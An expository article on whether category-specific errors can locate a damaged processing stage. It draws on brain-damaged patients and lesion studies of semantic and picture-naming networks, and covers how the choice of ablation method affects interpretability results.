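# Localising faults in neural networks through category-specific errors

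## How selective errors are supposed to reveal a faulty stage

Brain damage sometimes takes away a person's ability to recognise one kind of thing and leaves the rest more or less intact. Neuropsychologists reason that if a patient can recognise tools but not animals, some step between seeing a thing and knowing what it is has presumably broken, and the pattern of errors may show which step. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to artificial neural networks, which can also fail on some kinds of input and not others. The pattern of a network's errors may point to the part of its processing that is at fault.

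*Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) made the idea famous. It described four patients in London who had partly recovered from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged the temporal lobes on both sides of their brains. J.B.R., a 23-year-old electronics student, tried to identify 96 coloured pictures, half of animals and plants and half of inanimate objects with similarly common names. He identified 90% of the objects and 6% of the living things. S.B.Y., a naval officer, identified 75% of the objects and none of the living things. The gap was nearly as wide when the two men heard the names and had to define them. J.B.R. could explain that a briefcase is a small case in which students carry papers, but he answered "don't know" when asked to define a parrot.

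The usual shorthand for such a patient, that he can identify tools but not animals, is too neat. In a later test J.B.R. defined 12 common words from each of 26 categories, and so did a healthy man of similar age and occupation. Some of their scores were:

| Category | J.B.R. (of 12) | Healthy control (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 10 | 11 |
| Tools | 8 | 11 |
| Animals | 6 | 11 |
| Metals | 4 | 6 |
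| Insects | 3 | 10 |
| Musical instruments | 2 | 12 |
| Fruit | 0 | 9 |

J.B.R. got half of the common animals right, and he did worse on musical instruments, which people make, than on body parts, which are alive. Warrington and Shallice called both results anomalies. But his scores fell into two clusters, one nearly normal and one very low, and a statistical test rejected a single distribution. His deficit was therefore selective, although the distinction between living and non-living things describes it only roughly.

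Warrington and Shallice then argued by elimination that the fault lay in the semantic system, the store of knowledge about what things are. They ruled out eyesight and perception because J.B.R. matched 20 out of 20 photographs of objects taken from usual and unusual angles. They ruled out speech because the gap remained when patients only had to match a spoken word to one of five pictures. All four patients had severe memory loss, but this did not explain why J.B.R. also failed on foods (he got 20% of food pictures right, against 87% of objects), since people do not learn the names of foods later in life than the names of objects. J.B.R. also tended to succeed and fail on the same pictures when he took a test twice, which they read as a sign that the knowledge itself had decayed and that he had not merely lost access to it.

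J.B.R.'s case alone could not rule out a simpler explanation, that living things are harder for everybody and so suffer first from any damage. Warrington and Shallice therefore compared him with V.E.R., a patient from an earlier study who understood the spoken names of foods, animals and plants better than those of objects. J.B.R. alone shows a *single dissociation*, in which one lesion impairs performance on A and spares B. The two patients together show a *double dissociation*, in which a second lesion does the reverse. Difficulty alone cannot produce both patterns. Researchers also dispute whether a double dissociation proves that a system has separate modules, and much of the evidence comes from small networks without modules.

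### Planting damage in a network

An experimenter can choose the damage to a network, repeat it and undo it. A *processing stage* is any step between input and output, such as a layer, a group of layers or a separately trained part. Its *activations* are the numbers it outputs for a given input. A *lesion* is deliberate damage. It may be an *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution, or added noise. A *perturbation* changes a component's weights or activations without removing the component, for example by adding noise or a fixed direction. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the activations to test what information they contain. It does not damage the network, and it does not show whether the network uses that information.

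Researchers look for *category-specific errors*, which are failures that are much more common on one kind of input than on other kinds of comparable difficulty. An *error profile* is the full set of error rates across input categories or across types of wrong answer.

Ablation sounds like plain removal, but later layers need some number to work with, so the experimenter has to put something where the component's output was. Write *a(x)* for the activation on input *x*. The common choices are:

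- *Zero ablation* replaces *a(x)* with 0. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts an early use on BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads (components that move information between words). Researchers zeroed the heads one at a time and found that most contributed little.
- *Mean ablation* replaces *a(x)* with its average over many inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) took the average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text.
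- *Resample ablation* replaces *a(x)* with *a(x′)*, the activation on some other input *x′*.

Mean ablation inserts a component's average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different insertions. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that the two give different results in a nonlinear network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that both methods delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever is constant. If the experimenter averages over pictures of animals alone, the component still signals "some animal" and loses only which animal it is. Averaging over animals and tools together removes both. Two people could therefore ablate the same layer by the same method and get different category-specific errors because they chose different reference pictures.

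### From damage to errors, and from errors to damage

Experiments of this sort address the *forward question* of which errors follow from damage at a known site. Warrington and Shallice faced the *inverse question* of which site is damaged, given the errors, as does an engineer whose model misreads some pictures for no known reason. It is easy to mistake an answer to the forward question for an answer to the inverse one, and an invented example shows what goes wrong.

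Suppose a network has three stages, A, B and C, and exactly one is damaged. Experimenters have lesioned each stage many times. Damage to A produced errors on animals only in 60% of trials, damage to B in 30% and damage to C in 10%. Now a new copy of the network arrives with errors on animals only. If each stage was equally likely to break, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | animal-only errors) = (0.6 × ⅓) / (0.6 × ⅓ + 0.3 × ⅓ + 0.1 × ⅓) = 0.6

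and, in the same way, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The errors favour A over B by only two to one, and anyone who blames A will be wrong four times in ten. Yet a researcher who had lesioned only A could truthfully report that damage to A usually produces animal-only errors. That report is no help with the inverse question until someone has measured how often damage elsewhere does the same.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the stages' rates, not on the size of either rate. If the rates had been 6% for A and 0.3% for B, animal-only errors would be rare, but they would favour A by twenty to one. Prior odds also matter. If B were twice as likely to break as A, perhaps because it has more parts, the original figures would make the two stages equally likely to be at fault. Warrington and Shallice's elimination fits this scheme. They tested perception, speech and memory separately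 to try to show that the observed pattern had a probability close to zero under each rival explanation. That strategy works only if the list of rivals is complete, and it does not help when two stages are damaged at once.

Locating a fault also means something different in patients and in networks. The London patients' brain scans showed widespread damage, and the conclusion that their semantic system was at fault identified a step in a theory of comprehension rather than a place in the brain. Every layer of a network has an exact location, but the layers aren't labelled "semantic" or "perceptual", so a researcher who finds the damaged one may still not know what it did.

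### What the inference takes for granted

Researchers can infer the location of a fault from errors only if the undamaged components keep working as they did before the damage. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the *locality assumption*. It follows naturally from viewing the mind as a set of modules that each work on their own information. Farah argued that the assumption is probably wrong in general, and proposed treating processing as graded, interactive and *distributed*. In a distributed network, many units carry each item and each unit helps carry many items. On this view, damage in one place changes what happens in others. For example, if stage C settles on an answer only when it gets enough input from stage A, damage to A can cause errors in C even though C is intact. A researcher who assumes locality would then wrongly conclude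 that C is damaged.

Farah still used errors as evidence. She examined three disorders (loss of knowledge about living things, trouble in moving visual attention away from a place, and loss of conscious face recognition) and argued that in each the inferences were more plausible without the locality assumption. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, praised her account of the problems and described the assumption more bluntly, as roughly equating what a structure does with what goes wrong once it is damaged. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, found her treatment of the issues too loose for anyone to evaluate her claims.

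Artificial networks partly support that complaint, because "functioning as before" can mean two things for them. After an ablation, the weights of the undamaged layers are unchanged, so each layer still turns a given input into the same output. In this sense, locality holds by construction. But those layers now receive different inputs, so their activations can change a great deal. The inverse inference needs a stronger sense, in which the undamaged layers contribute to the answer much as they did before, and nothing in a network's design guarantees that.

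The inference also needs a baseline, because an error rate on animals means little without knowing how hard the animals were to name. A patient who names 60% of the animals and 80% of the tools in a test seems to have trouble with animals. But if healthy people of his age name 65% of the same animals and 95% of the same tools, he has lost 5 points on animals and 15 on tools, so his larger loss is on tools. Similarly, J.B.R.'s score of 4 out of 12 on metals looks less poor given that the healthy man scored only 6.

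*Illusions of Normality*, a 2005 review of the published patients by the psychologist Keith Laws, found that the overwhelming majority of studies had either no control data or unsuitable data, for instance from healthy people who made almost no errors. Such controls are at ceiling, so their scores cannot show which category is harder. His follow-up, *Categories, Controls and Ceilings* (2005), reduced his main demand to a comparison with a normal control group that scores below ceiling, and reported that no study in the literature met it. Laws did not deny that category-specific disorders exist, but he doubted that anyone had convincingly demonstrated a double dissociation between categories. This weakens the argument that Warrington and Shallice based on V.E.R.

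The obvious control for a lesioned network is the same network before the lesion, tested on the same inputs. This is a better comparison than any patient study could have, but it does not remove the ceiling problem. Suppose an image network scores 100% on both animals and tools, but the correct answer beats the runner-up narrowly for animals and comfortably for tools. Mild damage to any stage will then cause errors on animals first. The probabilities for A, B and C in the example above become nearly equal, so the selective errors do not help locate the fault. The experimenter therefore has to match the categories on the margin of success as well as on the score. If the network failed from the start, the baseline has to come from carefully matched inputs or from another network.

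Finally, the damage must not push the network into states that never occurred in training, because its errors may then reflect the unusual intervention more than the missing part's function. The main suspected cause of this problem is zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state, and therefore repeats its main experiments using mean values instead. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components of a transformer, the usual design for language models, read from and write to one shared running total. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can therefore disturb later components that do matter for it, so damage at one site can look like a fault at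 another. In the paper's pruning experiments, preserving the model's performance required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

Replacing a unit's output with its mean can do more damage than replacing it with zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero significantly less damaging in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The mean may be a value the unit never produces, as when a unit that outputs either 0 or 10 averages 5. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) instead tried each neuron's most frequent value. Resampling inserts only values that occur naturally, an advantage that *The Hydra Effect* stresses, but one picture's value among another picture's activations may still make a combination that is new to the network. No replacement is safe in every case.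 Error rates measured with zeros may also be a poor guide to the inverse question, because a model that went wrong through poor training may fail quite differently from one with zeros inserted.

### Which inputs fail, and which wrong answers come out

Researchers can also sort errors by the type of wrong answer rather than by the category of the input. Shown a cat, a patient or a network may answer "dog", which is close in meaning, "cap", which is close in sound, or "chair", which is neither. Several network studies that borrow from neuropsychology, particularly those on picture naming and aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage), concern errors that are selective in the type of wrong answer, so their results are not category-specific errors. A network could fail equally often on animals and tools even if almost all its wrong answers were close in meaning.

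Failure on one input category suggests which information the damage destroyed, while a wrong answer gives some indication of what survived. Someone who says "dog" for a cat has still recognised a furry pet, so the early visual steps probably worked. Comparing failures across input categories requires categories of equal difficulty. Types of wrong answer need a comparison with chance, because in a vocabulary full of short, similar words even random guesses will often sound like the target. If processing is *cascaded*, so that a stage passes on partial results before it has finished, several stages can contribute to one wrong answer.

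Warrington and Shallice's patients J.B.R. and S.B.Y. show how loosely selective errors can be connected to a faulty stage. Both had much the same trouble with living things, but their errors differed when they defined a long list of abstract and concrete words. Vague answers that kept some of the meaning made up 60% of S.B.Y.'s errors and 22% of J.B.R.'s. Definitions of a similar-sounding word, such as describing a tap on hearing "sap", made up 11% of S.B.Y.'s errors and 27% of J.B.R.'s. Warrington and Shallice ruled out a fault in early hearing because both men had to repeat each word correctly before defining it.

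Together, the two kinds of evidence can still narrow the search. Suppose that when the invented network fails only on animals, most of its wrong answers are close in meaning to the right ones in 80% of cases with damage to A and 20% of cases with damage to B. Seeing both patterns then favours A over B by eight to one, compared with two to one from the input categories alone. This calculation requires percentages measured within the animal-only failures. If the same weakness produces both patterns, multiplying their separate rates counts the same evidence twice.

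## Living and non-living things in a small semantic network

Some patients can no longer identify animals but can still identify tools. Warrington and Shallice suggested that the brain stores what things look like separately from what they do. They preferred this explanation to the idea that one part of the brain stores knowledge of living things. People tell a leopard from similar animals mainly by how it looks, but they tell a desk from other furniture mainly by what it is for, so damage to the visual store should mostly affect living things. This *sensory/functional account* may also explain why the London patients had trouble with gemstones and fabrics, which aren't alive but which people probably know by sight.

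On the sensory/functional account, a patient who has lost only visual knowledge should still know that parrots talk and that people keep them as pets, yet J.B.R. could say nothing about a parrot. Another patient identified only 58% of animals from non-visual descriptions such as "king of the jungle", which healthy people found easy. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, built a small network to test whether the account could explain such patients.

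### A network with no units for living things

They first needed to know how much visual and functional information each category involves. They gave 42 students dictionary definitions of the things on Warrington and Shallice's list. Half the students underlined words about an item's appearance, and half underlined words about what it does or is for. Farah and McClelland then built the ratios into the patterns that the network had to learn:

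| | Living things | Non-living things |
|---|---|---|
| Visual descriptions per definition | 2.68 | 1.57 |
| Functional descriptions per definition | 0.35 | 1.11 |
| Visual semantic units per item | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| Functional semantic units per item | 2.1 | 6.7 |

The students found more visual than functional descriptions for both living things (7.7 to 1) and non-living things (1.4 to 1). This result does not support the common claim that people know objects mainly by their use.

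The network had 24 name units, 24 picture units and 80 semantic units (60 visual and 20 functional). Connections ran in both directions within and between these groups, but none led directly from pictures to names. Ten living and ten non-living things each had a random pattern of +1s and −1s across all the name and picture units and some of the semantic units. To make the network name a picture, the experimenters set the picture units to that item's pattern, let activation circulate for ten cycles and read off the name units. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right name than to any of the other 19. They also ran the test in reverse, from names to pictures. The trained network made no errors in either direction.

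Farah and McClelland then destroyed a random share of the visual or the functional semantic units. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Units destroyed | Living things | Non-living things |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of visual units | 70% | 88% |
| 80% of visual units | 22% | 80% |
| 99% of visual units | 5% | 73% |
| 60% of functional units | 100% | 88% |
| 80% of functional units | 100% | 87% |
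| 99% of functional units | 100% | 73% |

The number of visual and functional units each item uses explains most of this category effect. A living thing uses about 18 semantic units, 16 of them visual. Destroying 80% of the visual units leaves it with about three visual and two functional units, or 29% of its pattern. A non-living thing uses about 16 semantic units and keeps nearly nine of them, or 53%. Destroying all the functional units instead leaves a living thing with 88% of its pattern and a non-living thing with only 58%. No unit stands for "living", and the lesion hits visual units at random.

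The two lesions have opposite effects, so the explanation can't be that one category was already harder for the network before the damage. The result also held in four variants of the network: one trained for less time, one trained for longer, one trained without a step that spreads each association over many connections, and one with equal numbers of visual and functional units.

### Why functional knowledge suffers too

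The network also reproduced the awkward finding about parrots. Farah and McClelland measured how closely the activity of the functional units matched the correct pattern, on a scale where the undamaged network scored 1. After they destroyed 80% of the visual units and left every functional unit intact, the score fell to 0.84 for non-living things and 0.70 for living things.

This happens because a unit's activation depends partly on input from the other units in the same pattern. The functional units of a living thing get most of this input from its 16 or so visual units, since there are very few other functional units to provide it. A non-living thing has about seven functional units, which can support one another when the visual units are lost. Farah and McClelland compared this to a critical mass, since the surviving part of a pattern may be too small to become fully active. Functional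 knowledge of living things was still less impaired than visual knowledge, as in most of the patients.

A tester who relied on the locality assumption here would see poor functional knowledge of animals and wrongly conclude that the functional store was damaged as well.

Even so, accuracy on the two categories together identifies which group of units is damaged in this network. Accuracy of 73% on non-living things could mean that nearly all the visual units or nearly all the functional units are gone. Accuracy on living things distinguishes the two cases, since it is 5% after the visual damage and 100% after the functional damage. But an investigator could only interpret the errors this way after learning which features each category depends on, which is part of what the investigator is trying to find out in a patient.

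Damage to connections can also produce errors on living things. When Farah and McClelland cut 80% of the connections from the name units to the visual semantic units, the network responded correctly to 30% of the names of living things, 66% of the names of non-living things, and all of the pictures. The neuropsychologists Rosaleen McCarthy and Elizabeth Warrington had studied a patient with a similar pattern, who identified 94% of living things from pictures but 33% from their spoken names. They had suggested that the brain might keep separate stores of knowledge for words and for pictures. The network produced its pattern with a single store, after damage to the connections leading into it from the name units.

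Cutting all of these connections raised the score for the names of non-living things to 80%. Farah and McClelland's explanation is that the last fifth of the connections had been passing on misleading signals, which disrupted the visual units' support from the functional units. So the number of errors is not always a good guide to the amount of damage.

This lesion also weakens Warrington and Shallice's argument from J.B.R.'s tendency to fail on the same pictures each time. Cutting connections in the network makes the same items fail each time too, because some items depend more than others on the missing connections. Consistent failure therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge is lost or the route to it is broken.

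### Separate systems for animals and plants

The main rival explanation, the *domain-specific account*, gives categories their own place in the brain. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, Caramazza and Shelton (1998) claimed that knowledge of animate and of inanimate things belongs to distinct systems that evolved separately and rely on different neural mechanisms. On their account, specialised mechanisms evolved because recognising animals and food plants quickly mattered enough for survival. A patient who loses knowledge of animals has damage to the animal system, so visual and functional knowledge of animals should disappear together, with no need for a critical mass. Farah and McClelland's most striking result therefore shows that the sensory/functional account can explain such patients, but it doesn't count against the domain-specific one.

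Patients who lose only some kinds of living things are more useful for distinguishing the accounts. J.B.R. defined half of the animals he was asked about and none of the fruit. Hillis and Caramazza (1991), in *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, asked two men with damage mainly in the left temporal lobe to name the same 144 pictures. Six months after a stroke, J.J. named 91% of the animals and 20% of everything else, and vegetables were among the things he had lost. P.S., who had a head injury, named 39% of the animals, 25% of the vegetables and 90% of the rest. Case reports also describe patients with much more trouble with animals than with fruit and vegetables.

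Such patients are a problem for a theory with only two kinds of feature. If knowledge of animals and vegetables is mainly visual, damage to visual knowledge should affect both categories, and damage to functional knowledge should spare both. J.J. fits neither pattern. A defender of the sensory/functional account can divide features more finely, for example by linking animals with movement, and fruit with colour and taste. Farah and McClelland noted that they could have divided functional knowledge further and added knowledge from other senses, such as hearing and touch. But if defenders can add a new kind of feature for every new dissociation, the account predicts little. The domain-specific account runs the same risk if its supporters add a new system for each new patient.

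In *Concepts and categories*, Mahon and Caramazza (2009) later drew on patient studies and brain imaging to conclude that the kind of object and the sensory modality jointly constrain how the brain organises knowledge. We can't tell from the small network how much each contributes, but it does show that category-specific errors are not, by themselves, evidence of a category-specific part.

Category effects can arise from features that tend to occur together, such as having eyes and being able to see, as well as from dividing semantic units by type of feature. Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen built a network that also grouped its features by type rather than by category, and found category effects after both localised and widespread damage. The effects depended mainly on correlations between features. If correlations alone can make a category vulnerable, category effects may not require separate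 visual and functional stores.

### One site, two kinds of damage

Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007) took up this possibility in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things* because two diseases that damage largely the same brain regions affect knowledge differently. Herpes simplex encephalitis, the infection that Warrington and Shallice's patients had survived, often leaves people knowing less about living things than about man-made ones. Semantic dementia, in which the front of the temporal lobes gradually wastes away, rarely does. Of 30 patients with semantic dementia tested with proper controls, only one did worse on living things than on man-made ones.

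The study compared seven encephalitis patients with seven dementia patients, matched on a test in which they heard a word and pointed to one of ten pictures. On a naming test of 30 animals and 30 man-made objects, the encephalitis patients named 61% of the animals and 83% of the objects. The four dementia patients who took the test averaged 45% on animals and 40% on objects. Healthy people scored at ceiling, so Laws's complaint applies. The comparison with dementia patients partly makes up for this, because if the animals had simply been harder for any damaged brain, those patients should also have named fewer animals than objects.

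Lambon Ralph and colleagues reproduced the contrast in a network with one semantic layer between a visual and a verbal layer. Every semantic unit helped represent every concept. The network learned 30 living and 30 man-made things, each set in six groups of five. The animal groups (birds, dogs, fish and so on) shared many features, while groups of objects such as cars and boats had little in common.

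They then damaged the connections into, out of and within the semantic layer. To model semantic dementia, they removed a growing share of the connections. To model encephalitis, they kept every connection but added a random positive or negative amount to its weight. They chose the levels of damage at which the network's word-picture matching came closest to each patient's score, and only then looked at naming. Removing connections made naming about equally bad for animals and objects. Adding noise made naming worse for animals than for objects, by about as much as in the encephalitis patients.

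Lambon Ralph and colleagues summed up the difference as dimming versus distortion. With noisy weights, strong signals still reach the semantic layer but push it in the wrong direction. A small push is enough to turn one animal into another because animals' representations lie close together, while those of objects are farther apart. With missing connections, the signals also become weaker. Similarity then helps the animals a little, since even a weak signal can bring the network close enough to settle on the correct animal or a similar one. Objects' representations aren't clustered in this way, so a weak signal may produce no name at all. With this kind of damage, the two categories end up with similar numbers of errors for different reasons.

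They had picked noise because they expected it to produce the encephalitis pattern, so the match is weak evidence on its own. They therefore tested three further predictions, and all three held in the patients:

- At the same level of comprehension, people with semantic dementia should name fewer things.
- People with encephalitis should more often give the name of a similar item, such as "dog" for a fox. People with dementia should more often say nothing or give a general word such as "animal".
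- The category effect in encephalitis should shrink when the task calls for specific names such as "kingfisher" or "Rolls Royce", because makes of car resemble each other as closely as kinds of bird do.

The encephalitis patients got 28% of the specific animal names and 34% of the specific object names right, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of seven patients could easily miss a modest effect, but this six-point gap was much smaller than the 22-point gap in ordinary naming. Lambon Ralph and colleagues concluded that these patients had no category-specific impairment as such, but had trouble telling similar things apart, which is harder with animals because they are more alike than objects are.

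### What happens with other training data

Farah and McClelland damaged their network only by destroying units and connections. They expected that other kinds of damage, such as noise, would not change the basic category effects. Lambon Ralph and colleagues' results suggest that this may not hold, at least in a network with a different design. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, asked how much those results depended on what the network had learned.

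The researchers trained the same kind of network on two sets of patterns. P1 came with a public release of the model, and they generated P2 from a statistical template in an earlier paper on the model by Timothy Rogers and colleagues. Each set had 48 items, eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, tools, vehicles and household objects, described by 216 features. In both sets, animals resembled each other more than objects did, as the theory requires. Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used a different set, so this was not a direct replication.

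Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each set and damaged them by severing connections, adding noise to the weights, removing semantic units, or scaling all the weights down by the same factor. For each kind of damage, they plotted naming accuracy against severity and measured the area between the curves for objects and animals. Positive numbers below mean that damage reduced accuracy more for animals. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Each kind of damage has its own scale of severity, so the sizes of the numbers can be compared only within a row.

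| Damage | Trained on P1 | Trained on P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Severed connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Noise added to weights | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
| Removed semantic units | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Scaled-down weights | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

With P1, Guest and colleagues reproduced the original finding that noise affected animals more than objects, while severing connections had no clear category effect. With P2, noise still affected animals more, though less strongly, but severing connections affected objects more. This greater effect on objects is the reverse of the encephalitis pattern and isn't typical of semantic dementia either. When they repeated the tests on 20 versions of P2, the effects of noise and severed connections generally recurred, while those of removed units and scaled weights averaged close to zero.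 Noise therefore harmed animals more with both sets, whereas the effect of severing connections depended on the training data.

Animals had about 42 features each in P1 but only 36 in P2, while the number for objects hardly differed. When Guest and colleagues gave the animals in P2 about as many features as those in P1, the network behaved as it had with P1. They concluded that the number of features an animal has and its similarity to other animals have opposite effects when connections are lost. On this view, the similar decline in both categories, which looked like semantic dementia, depends on these two effects happening to cancel out.

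They also doubted that severing connections "dims" signals. About half the weights in their trained networks were negative, so cutting connections at random removed inhibition about as often as excitation. Scaling all the weights down is a more natural way to weaken signals, and its effect reversed between the two sets. In other work, Lambon Ralph's group has since proposed a different explanation of the two diseases, based on damage to different pathways followed by relearning.

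The kind of damage mattered less in a network that makes tea or coffee one action at a time. Guest and colleagues ran similar tests on this network, adding noise to the units' activations as a fifth kind of damage, and every kind except scaling produced the same error profile. At mild to moderate levels of damage, the network tended to leave out a step when making coffee and to insert an unwanted one when making tea, apparently because it slipped from one routine into the other. Guest and colleagues suggest that the semantic network is more sensitive to the kind of damage because its categories differ in how many features their members have.

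It is therefore hard to locate a fault from a category effect alone. If Farah and McClelland's network fails mostly on living things, the fault is probably in its visual units or the connections to them. The network with a single semantic layer has no separate visual units, and there the same errors more likely come from noisy weights than from severed connections. Errors mostly on objects could come from lost functional units in the first network and severed connections in the second, if the training data resembled P2. The type of wrong answer might help, since noise in Lambon Ralph and colleagues' network led to confusions between similar items, and missing connections led to no answer or a general name. But Guest and colleagues compared naming accuracy between the two training sets, so their results don't show whether that difference also depends on the training data.

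## Naming pictures when processing stages overlap

Farah and McClelland's network fails on living things because of the way it stores meaning. But someone naming a picture has to recognise its shape before reaching its meaning, and has to find the word afterwards. A fault at any of these steps might cause trouble with animals. In *Cascade Processes in Picture Identification* (1988), Humphreys, Riddoch and Quinlan divided the task into three stages:

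- *Form* holds stored descriptions of what objects look like, including their overall shape and the arrangement of their parts.
- *Meaning* holds knowledge of what an object is for and what it goes with.
- *Name* holds the word and its sounds.

They assumed that natural objects look more alike than manmade ones, and that processing is cascaded, so that each stage passes on activation before it has finished. A picture of a dog then partly activates the stored shapes of foxes and wolves, which partly activate their own meanings and names. If the stage that recognises shapes had to finish first, it would pass on a single shape, and similar-looking animals would slow only that stage. In a cascade, the competition can continue while the name is being selected. This explained why healthy people name line drawings of manmade objects faster than those of natural ones.

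The assumption that living things look more alike than nonliving things holds for some measures and not others. Marques, Raposo and Almeida analysed a standard set of line drawings and found that the contours of living things overlapped more, but that living things scored lower on a separate measure of visual similarity.

### What a slow or weak level does

James McClelland had worked out the mathematics of cascades in *On the Time Relations of Mental Processes* (1979). In its simplest form, the activation *a* of level *n* changes according to

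d*a*ₙ/d*t* = *k*ₙ(*i*ₙ(*t*) − *a*ₙ(*t*))

where *i*ₙ is the input from the level before and *k*ₙ is a fixed rate. Each level moves towards its current input, quickly when it is far away and slowly when it is close. No level waits for the one before it to finish.

Suppose that form, meaning and name each cover half the remaining distance at every step, and that a picture gives the form level a constant input of 1. After three steps, form has reached 0.875, meaning 0.5 and name 0.125, so the name has started to become active before the shape is settled. Now suppose that damage slows one level, so that it covers only a quarter of the distance at each step. After five steps the activations are:

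| | Form | Meaning | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Slow form level | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Slow name level | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

A slow form level also delays meaning and name, because each level can only move towards the input it receives, whereas a slow name level delays only the name. Yet the name has the same activation at every step in both cases, because in a chain like this with no feedback, the timing of the output depends on the rates of the levels but not on their order. Someone who timed only the spoken names could tell that a level was slow, but not which one.

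The same is true of a level that is weak rather than slow. If the form level passes on only 70% of its activation, the meaning and name levels both settle at 70% of their normal values, however long the person looks at the picture. If the name level is weak instead, it again settles at 70%, but the meaning level is normal.

### The same errors from early and late damage

Similarity between objects turns a general weakness into category-specific errors, as another invented example shows. Suppose that a person produces a name only if

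target activation × (1 − similarity to competitors) > 0.15

and that similarity is 0.8 for animals and 0.3 for tools. Early damage cuts the target's activation from 1 to 0.7. Late damage leaves activation at 1 but makes names harder to produce, which raises the threshold to 0.25.

| | Animals | Tools | Threshold | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 | None |
| Early damage | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.15 | Animals only |
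| Late damage | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | Animals only |

Damage at either site produces the same errors, without careful tuning of the numbers. Early damage affects animals alone if it leaves activation between about 0.21 and 0.75, and late damage does so for any threshold from 0.20 up to 0.70. Animals fail first because they only just cleared the threshold before the damage. Neither kind of damage can make tools fail while animals survive, so that pattern in a patient needs a different explanation.

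Measuring activation between the stages does distinguish the two sites of damage. The target's meaning has an activation of 0.7 after the early damage and 1 after the late damage. A researcher can record this activation directly in a network. For a patient, the closest equivalent is a task that requires the meaning of a picture but not its name, such as sorting pictures by kind.

Crowding may arise among meanings as well as shapes. *Understanding What We See*, a review of how people get from vision to meaning, attributes some patients' trouble with living things to a failure to separate items in the denser parts of semantic space. Those patients still know that a picture shows an animal but can't tell which animal it is, and crowding by shape predicts much the same pattern.

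### Simulations of visual crowding

Humphreys, Lamote and Lloyd-Jones built a cascade network in 1995 that behaved much like the invented example. It had layers for form, meaning and name, and it represented ten animals and ten items of clothing. The animals' input patterns resembled each other more than the clothing patterns did, in line with people's ratings of how alike the items look. After damage to any layer, the network was slower and made more errors on animals than on clothing, although the difference in errors disappeared when the damage was severe.

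Gale, Done and Frank (2000), in *Visual crowding and category specific deficits for pictorial stimuli*, pointed out a weakness in this result. Someone who knows that a duck and a kingfisher are both birds may rate them as looking more alike than they do, so knowledge of meaning may have influenced the ratings. Gale and colleagues therefore trained a network on real pictures, mostly photographs, of animals, musical instruments, clothing and furniture. Each category had seven kinds of thing, such as snakes and frogs among the animals. The full set had 560 greyscale images, including mirror images and lighter or darker copies.

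The network had two parts, trained separately. The first was a map of 100 units that arranged the images by visual likeness, without using labels. If the four categories had been equally varied in appearance, the images in each should have had about 25 units as their best matches. Furniture images were matched to 34.5% of the units and clothing images to 28.3%, which left about 37% for animals and musical instruments together. Images of animals and instruments tended to share units, while a lamp or a clock often had a unit to itself. Gale and colleagues called this sharing *visual crowding*.

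The second part learned to turn the map's output into a pattern over 32 semantic units. Half of each pattern stood for the broad category and half for the particular kind of thing. Gale and colleagues balanced the patterns so that no category had richer or more overlapping meanings than another, which meant that any category effect had to come from the pictures. They then removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the connections at one of three sites and measured how far the semantic units strayed from their correct values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

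| Damaged connections | Animals and instruments | Clothing and furniture |
|---|---|---|
| From the map to the hidden layer | 0.265 | 0.164 |
| From the hidden layer to the semantic units | 0.121 | 0.110 |
| Among the semantic units | 0.082 | 0.066 |

The crowded categories did worse after damage at every site, though the difference was not statistically significant for the middle set of connections. For the units that identified the particular kind of thing, the difference was significant at all three sites. As in the invented example, we can't tell where the damage is from which categories suffer.

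The size of the gap is more informative, since it was by far the largest after early damage. Gale and colleagues suggest that the hidden layer had learned to represent similar images more distinctly, so damage after that layer caused less confusion between them. But the network's errors also grew steeply with the number of missing connections. An investigator who doesn't know how severe the damage is may be unable to tell a mild early lesion from a severe late one.

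The simulations also suggest why J.B.R. had trouble with musical instruments, a difficulty Warrington and Shallice had found anomalous. Instruments are manmade, but in this network they were visually crowded in the same way as animals. This can't fully explain J.B.R.'s trouble, since he also failed to define instruments when he only heard their names. Gale and colleagues accept that their model deals comfortably only with pictures. It also doesn't explain patients who lose knowledge of manmade things.

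The category effect reversed in undamaged networks tested on unfamiliar pictures. These networks recognised furniture least accurately, because a new chair may look little like the chairs they had learned. When the members of a category look alike, they are hard to tell apart, but the network can easily generalise to new ones.

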